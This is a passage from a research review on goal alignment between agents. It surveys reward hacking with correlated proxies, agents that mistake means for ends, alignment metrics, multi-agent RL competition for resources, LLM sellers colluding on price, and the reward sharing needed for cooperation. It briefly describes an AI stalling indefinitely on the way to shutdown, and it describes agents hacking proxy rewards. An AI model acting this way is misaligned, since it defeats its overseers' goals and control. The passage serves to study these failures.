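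Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure correlation only over the situations that an ordinary policy visits. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under normal driving, but when the cars learned to maximise average speed, commutes were longer than under the ordinary policy.

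Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a correlation can support a guarantee if the agent is penalized for straying too far from the ordinary policy's mix of states and actions. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst case among all proxies with a given correlation to the true reward, and get better worst-case results than with the penalty. Both methods restrict how the agent uses the correlated proxy, whereas Agent A in the gridworld has no such restriction.

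### Mistaking the means for the end

The house designs are contrived, since A has no reason to love the one design H hates. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a mistake that could easily happen in practice. An assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes her means for her end will serve more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

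Their main example has three states:

1. In the *common state*, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
2. In the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes, or move on to the terminal goal.
3. In the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental goal and one in the terminal goal. It earns a total reward of 99 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

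Suppose the designers give the agent a reward function that is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 for the instrumental goal. The 5 is only a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

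The agent stays in the instrumental goal forever and gets the worst possible true reward. It passes up the reward of 100 in the adjacent state because collecting it would mean a long wait before it could earn anything again. With these numbers, any mistaken reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal traps the agent there. The correlation between the true and mistaken rewards across the three states is over 0.99.

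Only far-sighted agents fail in this way. At these values, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.96 would still take the 100, because it gives too little weight to the wait that follows.

Marklund and colleagues consider an agent whose reward function is, up to shifting and rescaling, a weighted average of a state's true reward and its value. They call the weight on the value the *degree of conflation*. The mistake in the table corresponds to a degree of about 6%. They prove that for any fixed degree above zero, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

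They also show how such a reward function could arise. A common way to learn what people want is to show them pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, but people also care about the state the agent ends up in. If the clips are single moves from the same starting point and there is enough data, the method learns the states' values instead of their rewards. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

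The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the best states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding state on the way to them is easy to stay in. Their best evidence is an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent, which had learned its reward function from human feedback, stayed on the top rung instead of going on to finish the level. They also imagine an AI whose user wants it to shut down. If the AI gets some reward for each step towards shutdown, it has a reason to keep taking those steps without ever finishing.

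These examples concern how badly H can do when A acts for it with almost the right goal. None includes a second agent competing for anything, so they don't show what α would be. Still, they are a reason not to treat a high reward correlation as a safety margin.

### Measuring alignment by the best compromise

In *question about defining alignment in simple setting*, Turner asked how to quantify alignment in games that lie between constant-sum games and games with identical rewards.

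Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, propose comparing the best total reward that the players can reach with the total they would get if everyone could have their own favourite outcome at once:

alignment score = the highest total reward in any one outcome − the sum of each player's highest reward

The score is 0 if one outcome is best for everyone, and negative otherwise. When Ann and Ben choose between boxing and ballet, the best total is 3 + 2 = 5 and the sum of their personal bests is 3 + 3 = 6, so the score is 5 − 6 = −1. In the version where Ann wants to avoid Ben, the best total is only 3, so the score falls to 3 − 6 = −3.

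The same approach separates poor alignment from poor coordination. If Ann and Ben want to meet but go to different events, they get 0. Of the 6 points they could ideally have had, they lose 1 because their tastes differ and 5 because they failed to coordinate. A correlation between their rewards can't separate these two losses.

Stavrianos and Turner don't claim that their measure is the only correct one, and they leave open how it relates to POWER. A single outcome with a huge payoff, such as winning the lottery, can change the score drastically even if it is very unlikely. The score also depends on the units of each player's rewards. In their examples, matching pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma both score −2, although players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a lot to gain from cooperating. They attribute the tie to their arbitrary choice of reward sizes.

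For the 100 house designs, the score is only −1, because H's favourite design gives A 99 of its possible 100 points. The score is useful if H and A can bargain, since A would lose only one point by building H's favourite, but it doesn't help if A decides alone.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops a similar idea for AI agents that act on behalf of different people. The method puts each agent's preferences on a common scale and measures how far they are from those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total. The closer they are, the smaller the largest possible gap between the best achievable total and the ideal one.

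But Sourbut and colleagues also prove that agents can be almost perfectly aligned by this measure and still reach a terrible result, even if each agent faithfully serves its own user and plays optimally. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The players' rewards never differ by more than 4, so their interests are almost the same. Yet each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2.

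### Measuring alignment across a population

All these measures compare a few agents with known reward functions. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) instead considers a population of people and AI systems who may agree on some subjects and disagree on others. For each subject, misalignment is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. If a large population splits evenly between two incompatible goals, the misalignment is about 1/2, and with four such goals it is about 3/4. The paper then weights each disagreement by how much the two agents care about the subject, and averages over subjects.

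In one example, a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation system have a misalignment of 0.09 over groceries, where the customer's goal is convenience and the others' goal is sales. The misalignment is 0.42 over household goods, because the customer is trying to avoid the impulse purchases that the system promotes. The average, 0.26, is less useful than the separate figures, which show where the customer should be wary of the system's advice.

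Kierans and colleagues supplied estimates for the probabilities of conflict in this example, whereas the calculation in the gridworld experiments is meant to work out whether goals conflict. The Kierans model also leaves out differences in power between agents and any benefits they might get from one another, so an AI that could overrule everybody would count the same as a single shopper.

Averaging can also hide a serious conflict. In another example, a self-driving car and a pedestrian may disagree over how to avoid eight kinds of traffic incident. With the weights Kierans and colleagues chose, complete conflict over all eight would give an overall misalignment of only 0.21. The misalignment over pedestrian collisions alone would be 0.70.

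## Do agents that learn by trial and error compete over shared resources?

Agents H and A never learned from experience, and their POWER is an average over many goals they might have. Other researchers have given each agent one fixed goal, let it learn by trial and error, and recorded what it did.

Showing that a resource gives an agent high POWER does not show that the agent will learn to compete for it. Someone with the only ladder in an orchard has high POWER, because a ladder helps with many jobs besides picking fruit. But a person who only wants apples may not learn to hide the ladder from other pickers, because the idea may never occur to them or the low branches may hold enough apples for everyone.

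Most of these learning agents have symmetric goals. Each agent's goal is to get apples or computing power for itself, regardless of where the others are. In the gridworld, such agents had no conflict as long as they could pass through each other. If learning agents with these goals conflict, the cause must be a shared supply or something one agent can do to another.

### Apples and wolves

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, designed two games to study this question. In the first, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits carry no reward or penalty, so the only reason for an agent to fire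 is to have the apples to itself while the other is gone.

Each agent had its own small neural network, saw only part of the map and treated the other agent as part of the environment. After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples came back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. The differences appeared early in training, and where firing rates changed later, they almost always rose.

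A calculation with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose two agents split the supply of apples evenly, and each can pick at most 0.2 apples per step because it has to walk between apples. Suppose also that removing the rival takes ten steps, during which the attacker picks nothing.

| New apples per step | Each agent's share with both in play | One agent's harvest alone | When removing the rival pays |
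|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | If it lasts more than 10 steps |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | If it lasts more than 30 steps |
| 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | If it lasts more than 90 steps |
| 0.40 or more | 0.20 | 0.20 | Never |

In the last row, there are at least as many apples as two agents can pick, so removing one agent doesn't help the other. Leibo and colleagues found that when apples were very plentiful, even far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack. When apples were scarcer, agents with a higher discount factor attacked more, probably because an attack takes time now and yields more apples only later. For the same reason, blocking H in the maze was worthwhile only for a far-sighted A.

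Leibo and colleagues then treated each learned policy as a single choice. They took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, took aggressive ones from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals, and matched them against each other. In many versions of the game this produced a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Most of these were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent could take all the apples from a peaceful one. Two aggressive agents kept removing each other in turn, so each got some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time.

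In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When either one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch or the distance was larger. Some pairs found each other first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. A wolf doesn't get less by sharing a catch, so neither has a reason to keep the other away.

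Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. Letting agents learn from a larger store of past experience reduced aggression in Gathering, apparently because it helped them dodge more than it helped them aim.

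### Twelve agents in one orchard

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studied a supply that agents can destroy. In its game, a forerunner of Commons Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are nearby.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
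|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never, until the next episode |

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples without exhausting them. This was in its interest because it would collect whatever grew back. If leaving one apple on the tree leads to four apples later, a lone agent gets all four, but an agent sharing with eleven others can expect only a third of an apple, so it does better to pick the first one now.

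Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on a larger map and gave each a beam that took any agent it hit out of the game for 25 steps. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam because they gained nothing from it. Then they became so efficient that the apples had no time to recover. At the low point, they stripped the map bare by about the middle of each episode and collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

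After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover. Agents had learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began removing rivals when apples were more plentiful too. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

This recovery happened because some agents were out of the game at any moment, leaving fewer to pick apples, and not because the agents showed restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. Fighting therefore solved the overuse problem, at least as measured by the total harvest.

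In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to guard a small territory, where it kept the apples growing. It collected more than the others, who depleted most of the rest of the map. When all twelve had beams and the map had walled regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard a region took a much larger share than the others. Its lead faded if the regions were equally fertile, but lasted if one region was better than the rest. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls.

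Holding territory is a clear example of an instrumental goal that agents can learn. The agents were rewarded only for apples, but keeping others out of a region was a good way to get apples. Holding territory was also another social dilemma. Late in training, agents that used the beam did better than agents that didn't, however many others used it, but the group did best when seven agents didn't use it.

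Perolat and colleagues conclude that agents may sometimes learn by trial and error to use a shared resource sustainably, without the bargaining and rule-making that people rely on. Their agents couldn't bargain or make rules, so the experiments don't show whether agents that could bargain would still fight.

### Taking things one doesn't need

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) studied agents with directly opposed terminal goals. They trained two teams of one to three agents each to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, every hider got a reward of 1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite reward. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents got no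 reward for touching objects.

Agents can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers have to stand still for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The two teams then went through a series of strategies:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them.
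3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building a shelter.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulated physics allowed an agent to move a box while standing on it.
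6. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

The fourth strategy differs from anything in the orchard because the hiders locked the ramps away only to keep the seekers from using them. Ramps weren't scarce, and the hiders had no use for them. When goals are directly opposed, anything that helps one side hurts the other, so each side has a reason to take a resource even when there is plenty for both.

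Locking was particularly effective because the other team couldn't undo it. If the seekers had been able to unlock ramps, moving them to the edge would only have delayed an attack. Teammates, who had identical goals, divided the work. During the preparation time, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

A useful strategy can still be hard to discover. Baker and colleagues expected ramp-locking to be the last stage and were surprised when two more followed. Agents trained with much less data in each update never reached the ramp-locking stage, and agents trained on less varied maps went through fewer stages. So if an agent doesn't seize a resource, it may only be because it hasn't yet learned how.

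### Seven language models and a limited resource

These early experiments started with untrained networks. Two studies from March 2026 instead used language models, which already have abilities from earlier training. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource with room for only C of them, like seven electric cars sharing C charging points. C ranged from 1 to 6. If no more than C agents try, those that tried score 1 and the others lose 1. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded, so those that tried lose 1 and the others score 1.

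The agents used six different models with 124 to 410 million parameters. These are tiny by current standards, but Johnson argues that devices without a reliable internet connection will run models of about this size. Each model received the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds and predicted how many would try in the next. Separate code turned this prediction into a probability of trying. Each agent also had a *disposition*, a setting that determined how strongly it followed its model's prediction or acted against it.

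Johnson compared five populations:

| Population | Different models | Dispositions that adapt to rewards | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent coin-flippers | No | No | No |
| 2. Identical learners | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Diverse agents | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Diverse learners | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Diverse learners in groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners the most. When there was room for more than half, the two populations of diverse learners did best, with almost no overloads. This was partly because only three or four agents usually tried, even when there was room for more, so some capacity went unused.

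Groups helped when the resource was scarce and hurt slightly when it was plentiful. The seven agents usually split into two groups of three with opposite dispositions and one agent on its own. Three agents acting together cause smaller swings in demand than seven do. In a version with fifteen agents, adding groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six agents, but increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for ten.

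With one place available, each coin-flipper tries with probability 1/7, so more than one tries in about 26% of rounds. The diverse learners in groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Johnson sets the coin-flippers' probability to C/7, which already accounts for the capacity and the number of agents. The other agents know neither. The comparison therefore doesn't show that simpler agents do better when they have the same information.

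Johnson also reports that some individuals benefit from the chaos. With one place available, agents in groups that mostly followed their model's prediction won 84.2% of the time. This doesn't show that they captured the resource, because an agent also wins by staying away when the resource is overloaded. If 91.5% of rounds end in an overload, an agent that never tries to use the resource wins about that often.

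The agents also couldn't keep each other out. The overloads came from poor coordination between agents that couldn't communicate. Johnson wrote code that sorted the agents into groups by disposition, and he leaves open whether they would form such groups on their own. He also reports that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game, though all three are now well behind the best systems.

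### Five agents on one server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether the wording of agents' goals makes a difference. Five language-model agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 units, and more computing power meant better work. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut them all:

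amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)²

The penalty is steep enough to waste computing power, as a few cases show.

| Requests | Total requested | What each agent receives | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All request 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| One requests 8, the others 4 | 24 | 5.6 for the one, 2.8 for the others | 16.7 |
| One requests 4, the others 8 | 36 | 1.2 for the one, 2.5 for the others | 11.1 |
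| All request 8 | 40 | 2 | 10 |

An agent that cares only about its own computing power in the current round should always request 8. Requesting more gets it more as long as its request is below the other four agents' combined total, which is always at least 8. The game is a five-player social dilemma because if all five do this, each receives 2 units, the same as if all had requested the minimum.

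Huang and colleagues gave the agents the same two aims, doing good work and avoiding cuts, in three different wordings. The self-first wording made the quality of the agent's own work the main goal, the system-first wording made avoiding cuts the main goal, and the third wording gave both aims without ranking them. The server lost less to cuts under the system-first and unranked wordings than under the self-first wording, but cuts still occurred under all three.

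The agents saw reports of the cuts after each round, and Huang and colleagues say some refused to ask for less and counted on others to do so. That explanation fits the self-first version well. But in the system-first version, all five agents had the same main goal and could have achieved it by requesting 4 each. They had no way to negotiate, so part of the problem may have been coordination. With only three repetitions of each version, it is hard to know how stable the differences are.

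The server's rules were the same in all three versions, so the improvement shows that stated goals can affect how hard agents compete for a fixed supply. But a model may not fully adopt the goal in its instructions, so changing an instruction isn't quite the same as changing a terminal goal.

### When competition appears and when it doesn't

Agents competed for a resource when one agent's use of it left less for another, or when one agent's success meant another's failure. Whether agents could exclude others from the resource affected how they competed.

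| Situation | Does one agent's use leave less for others? | Can agents exclude others? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, scarce apples | Yes | Yes | Frequent attacks |
| Gathering, very plentiful apples | Hardly | Yes | No attacks |
| Wolfpack, large bonus | No | No | Hunting together |
| Orchard without beams | Yes | No | Overuse |
| Orchard with beams | Yes | Yes | Attacks and a larger harvest |
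| Ramps in hide-and-seek | No, but the teams' goals are opposed | Yes | Hiders locked the ramps away |
| Shared server | Yes | No | Excessive requests |

Researchers built these games to make conflict possible, so the games can show what causes it but not how common it is. They also show that scarcity alone doesn't determine who loses. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents each needed a six-hour block of processor time and then a four-hour block. The price rose after the first 20 hours, and the agents couldn't afford any more. An agent that finished a block could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, the first agent in the queue promoted the third over the second, and the third often promoted the first in return. When promotions were free, these two tended to use all 20 hours and the second agent got nothing.

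The alliance harmed the agent it excluded but let the other two complete their jobs, much as removing agents from the orchard let the apples recover. If the agents had kept to the original queue, their three six-hour blocks would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little time for anyone's four-hour block, so nobody would have finished. A fee of $80 per promotion made the alliance shorter-lived.

Agents can also fail to compete when standard theory predicts that they will. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods that cost them 10 each. In every round, the seller with the lowest price got the sale, and tied sellers split the profit. If all three charge 15, each makes about 1.67 per round, but one that drops its price to 14 makes 4. Standard theory therefore predicts that undercutting will push the price down towards 10.

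The sellers could send each other messages but were not told to cooperate. With basic instructions, prices climbed or stayed high in one of five runs. This happened in none of five runs when the sellers were advised to value long-term returns, and in three when they were also given a patient, long-term personality. In one run, all three sellers wrote about avoiding price wars and charged 15 in every round instead of competing, at the buyers' expense.

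## How much reward must learning agents share before they cooperate?

In the orchard and on the shared server, agents competed because the rules made one agent's gain another's loss. Other researchers have kept a game's rules fixed and varied how much each agent gains from the others' success, to find how much is needed before selfish learners start to cooperate.

### Pong with changed rewards

An early experiment of this kind used the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) gave each paddle its own neural network, whose only input was the screen and which treated the other player as part of the environment. A player that missed the ball always received a reward of −1. The researchers varied ρ, the reward for getting the ball past the other player,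 in steps from +1, as in the ordinary game, down to −1, where both players lose equally whenever either one misses.

| Reward for scoring, ρ | Paddle hits per rally | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
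| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

At any ρ below 1, each miss lowers the players' combined reward by 1 − ρ, so they would maximize it by keeping the ball in play forever. They didn't learn to do this until ρ was lowered to −0.75. Rallies got shorter as ρ fell from 0.75 to 0. At ρ = 0 and below, the players also avoided serving, and the ball came back into play only when one of them made a random move.

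In the most cooperative games, the players sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight back and forth. An accidental move there can shift a paddle in only one direction. They didn't always find this strategy, so rally length varied greatly at the two lowest values of ρ.

Incentives explain part of the delay. At ρ = −0.5 both players lose when a rally ends, but each loses less if the other misses, so a player that might miss the next ball still has a reason to make its own shots hard to return. Tampuu and colleagues also blame their learning method, which overestimates future rewards. They think more accurate estimates might produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the delay was due to the rewards and how much to the players' limited skill.

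### Social dilemmas and the self-interest level

Skill doesn't matter in a game small enough to solve by hand. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies social dilemmas in which each player either cooperates or defects. By its definition, a player can gain by defecting, but everyone is worse off if all defect. The definition also requires that a player who cooperates instead of defecting always raises the group's total reward.

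Suppose Ann is a plumber and Ben is an electrician. On Saturday, each can either do a paid job, which is worth 1 to them, or fix up the other's house, which is worth 3 to the other. The table gives Ann's reward first.

| | Ben helps Ann | Ben does a paid job |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps Ben | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann does a paid job | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever Ben does, Ann gets 1 more by taking the paid job, and the same goes for Ben. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

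Willis and colleagues propose *reward exchange* as a remedy. Before the game, the players make a binding agreement that each will keep a share s of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level*, s\*, is the largest share each player can keep while cooperation remains each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

If Ann does the paid job, she earns 1 and keeps s of it. If she helps Ben instead, he gets 3 more and passes on a share 1 − s to her. She should therefore help him if

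3(1 − s) > s, which means s < 3/4.

At exactly 3/4 she is indifferent, and at any lower share she does better by helping. So s\* = 3/4.

When both help, the agreement leaves their incomes unchanged, because each hands over a quarter of 3 and receives a quarter of 3. Ann's terminal goal can still be her own income, with Ben's income as a means to it. The sums would be the same if she cared about Ben's income for its own sake, at a third of the weight she gives her own. An experiment with shared rewards can therefore represent either selfish agents with a contract or agents that partly want the same thing.

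Among selfish agents, a contract to share rewards works only if they all value the reward equally and the contract can be enforced. Even then, a player may have reason not to sign. In the game of Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. But in Willis and colleagues' version, a player who is sure the other will cooperate can get 4 by defecting and only 3 under the agreement.

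An older measure sets a lower bar. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask what fraction of the group's total reward one would have to add to each player's own reward before an outcome that is best for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. For two-player dilemmas in which defecting against a cooperator pays more than mutual cooperation, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, derive the formula

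selfishness level = (T − R)/(2R − T),

where R is the reward for mutual cooperation and T is the reward for defecting against a cooperator. For Ann and Ben this gives (4 − 3)/(6 − 4) = 1/2. Adding half of the total to Ann's reward gives her own income a weight of 1.5 and Ben's a weight of 0.5, the same ratio as when she keeps 3/4.

The two measures give different values for games like the *stag hunt*, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates but earns nothing if the other player defects. The selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues get s\* = 2/3 for their version of the game because they require cooperation to be the best choice even when the other player defects.

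Apt and Schäfer also found that the selfishness level is infinite in a standard model of overusing a common resource, where players can take any amount within a range. Anyone who weights their own reward even slightly more than other people's will take slightly more than is best for the group. Ann and Ben have a sharp threshold because they can't reduce their help by a small amount. In a game with many degrees of cooperation, we have to decide how close to the best outcome is close enough.

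### What changes with more players

Let c be the total benefit that a cooperating player gives to others, and d what a player gains by defecting. With n players, each of the others passes on a share (1 − s)/(n − 1) of its reward to Ann. Cooperating is better for her if

c(1 − s)/(n − 1) > ds, which gives s\* = c/(c + d(n − 1)).

| Players, with c = 3 and d = 1 | s\* | Share received from each other player |
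|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In every row, a player's own reward counts three times as much as any other player's, even where players keep only 3% of their reward. The share that players can keep falls as the group grows because the rest is divided among more people, so we can't compare s\* between groups of different sizes without allowing for this.

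Equal sharing can also make players give away more reward than necessary. Suppose three players sit in a ring and each can help only the next one. With equal sharing, s\* is 3/5, because half of what each player gives away goes to someone who does nothing for them. If players instead give a quarter of their reward only to the player who can help them, each can keep 3/4. Willis and colleagues show that this works for a ring of any size. When each player's help benefits everyone else equally, choosing who receives the reward makes no difference, and three players can each keep at most 3/5.

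### Estimating the level for agents that learn

Games like Commons Harvest have too many strategies to list, let alone compare by hand. Roesch and colleagues added 100 times the group's total reward to each agent's own reward in Clean Up and Harvest, two games about a shared supply of apples, and the agents did noticeably better as a group. But this gives an agent's own reward a weight of 101 and everyone else's a weight of 100. Because these weights are nearly equal, we learn little from the experiment about how much sharing is enough.

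In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for how much reward agents must share before they cooperate. In their version of Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 each from six patches, with the same kind of regrowth as in the orchard. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but no apples grow once pollution in a river reaches 40%, and cleaning the river earns no reward.

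Each agent had its own neural network and learned separately. The training had two parts:

1. One agent learned the game alone, and the researchers then added others one at a time until the group was complete. Every agent kept all of its own reward.
2. The researchers lowered s in nine steps. At the first step an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as each other agent's, and at the last they counted equally.

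Every stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 moves, and the whole procedure ran five times from different random seeds. The gradual build-up, called a *curriculum*, let agents learn how the world worked before they had to deal with each other. Starting the second part with selfish agents made the test harder. If agents that have learned to be selfish become cooperative at some value of s, a group probably can't get stuck in selfish behavior at that value.

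In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents managed the apples well without sharing any reward. With five or more, the harvest collapsed because, as in the orchard, each agent had too little to gain from leaving apples unpicked so that more could grow.

Reward sharing then reversed the collapse. The table shows the group's total reward near the threshold (mean and standard deviation over the five runs).

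| Share kept, s | Weight of own reward relative to each other agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

Willis and colleagues took s\* to be the largest share at which the total was not statistically worse than the best total they measured. They used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group. The resulting s\* was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. By this measure, Commons Harvest is about as hard as a seven-player version of Ann and Ben's problem, where s\* is 0.33, and Clean Up is slightly harder.

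The difference between the two games depends on the cut-off for significance. In Clean Up, the test gave a p-value of 0.06 for s = 0.29, which Willis and colleagues counted as worse because it was below 0.1. The more common cut-off of 0.05 would have put both games in the same range. The agents also kept training as s fell, so some of the improvement could come from those at 0.29 having had more practice than those at 0.33.

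A second experiment reduces this worry by moving new agents straight from single-agent training to a full group with one fixed value of s. Agents that kept all their reward never became cooperative. Agents at s\* did, as did agents that kept slightly more, although they took longer. The estimated level is therefore the share at which selfish agents reliably become cooperative within the training time. Agents that haven't yet become selfish may be able to keep more and still learn to cooperate.

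Willis and colleagues also checked that the games were social dilemmas by mixing selfish and cooperative agents in every proportion. In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the total reward, but an agent always got more by being selfish. In Clean Up, the total reward jumped when a second cooperator joined, because one agent can't clean the river as fast as it gets dirty.

In recordings of Clean Up from before rewards were shared, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. A rough calculation shows why this can be reasonable. At s = 0.25, the cleaner would receive an eighth of every apple picked. If the other six agents picked equal amounts, each would get about 15% of the total, compared with the cleaner's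 12.5%.

### A dilemma that wasn't one

Willis and colleagues expected a third game, Externality Mushrooms, to be a dilemma as well. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours:

| Mushroom | Effect of eating it |
|---|---|
| Red | 1 for the eater |
| Green | 2, divided equally among all five agents |
| Blue | 3, divided equally among the other four agents |
| Orange | Destroys red mushrooms |

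Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward in the mushroom game, although selfish agents seem to have good reason to eat red mushrooms, since a green one gives the eater only 0.4. When Willis and colleagues mixed different kinds of agents, the total was highest with one selfish agent in the group, so the game doesn't meet their definition of a social dilemma.

The explanation is that eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms now will later get a fifth of the value of the extra green ones that others eat. In general, a purely selfish agent would do better by eating green.

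Agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't discover this. The benefit arrives many moves later and through other agents, so they couldn't easily trace it back to what they had eaten. They ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and all earned little. Agents that had gone through the curriculum learned to eat green mushrooms. A lone agent gets the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom, so it is an obvious choice over a red one, and the agents kept eating green as the group grew.

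The agents in the first group needed a better way to learn, but someone who saw only that group might have concluded that their interests conflicted and that they needed a contract. Conversely, agents may look cooperative only because they haven't yet learned how to exploit each other. In Gathering, for example, attacking a rival was the harder skill.

### Why not share everything?

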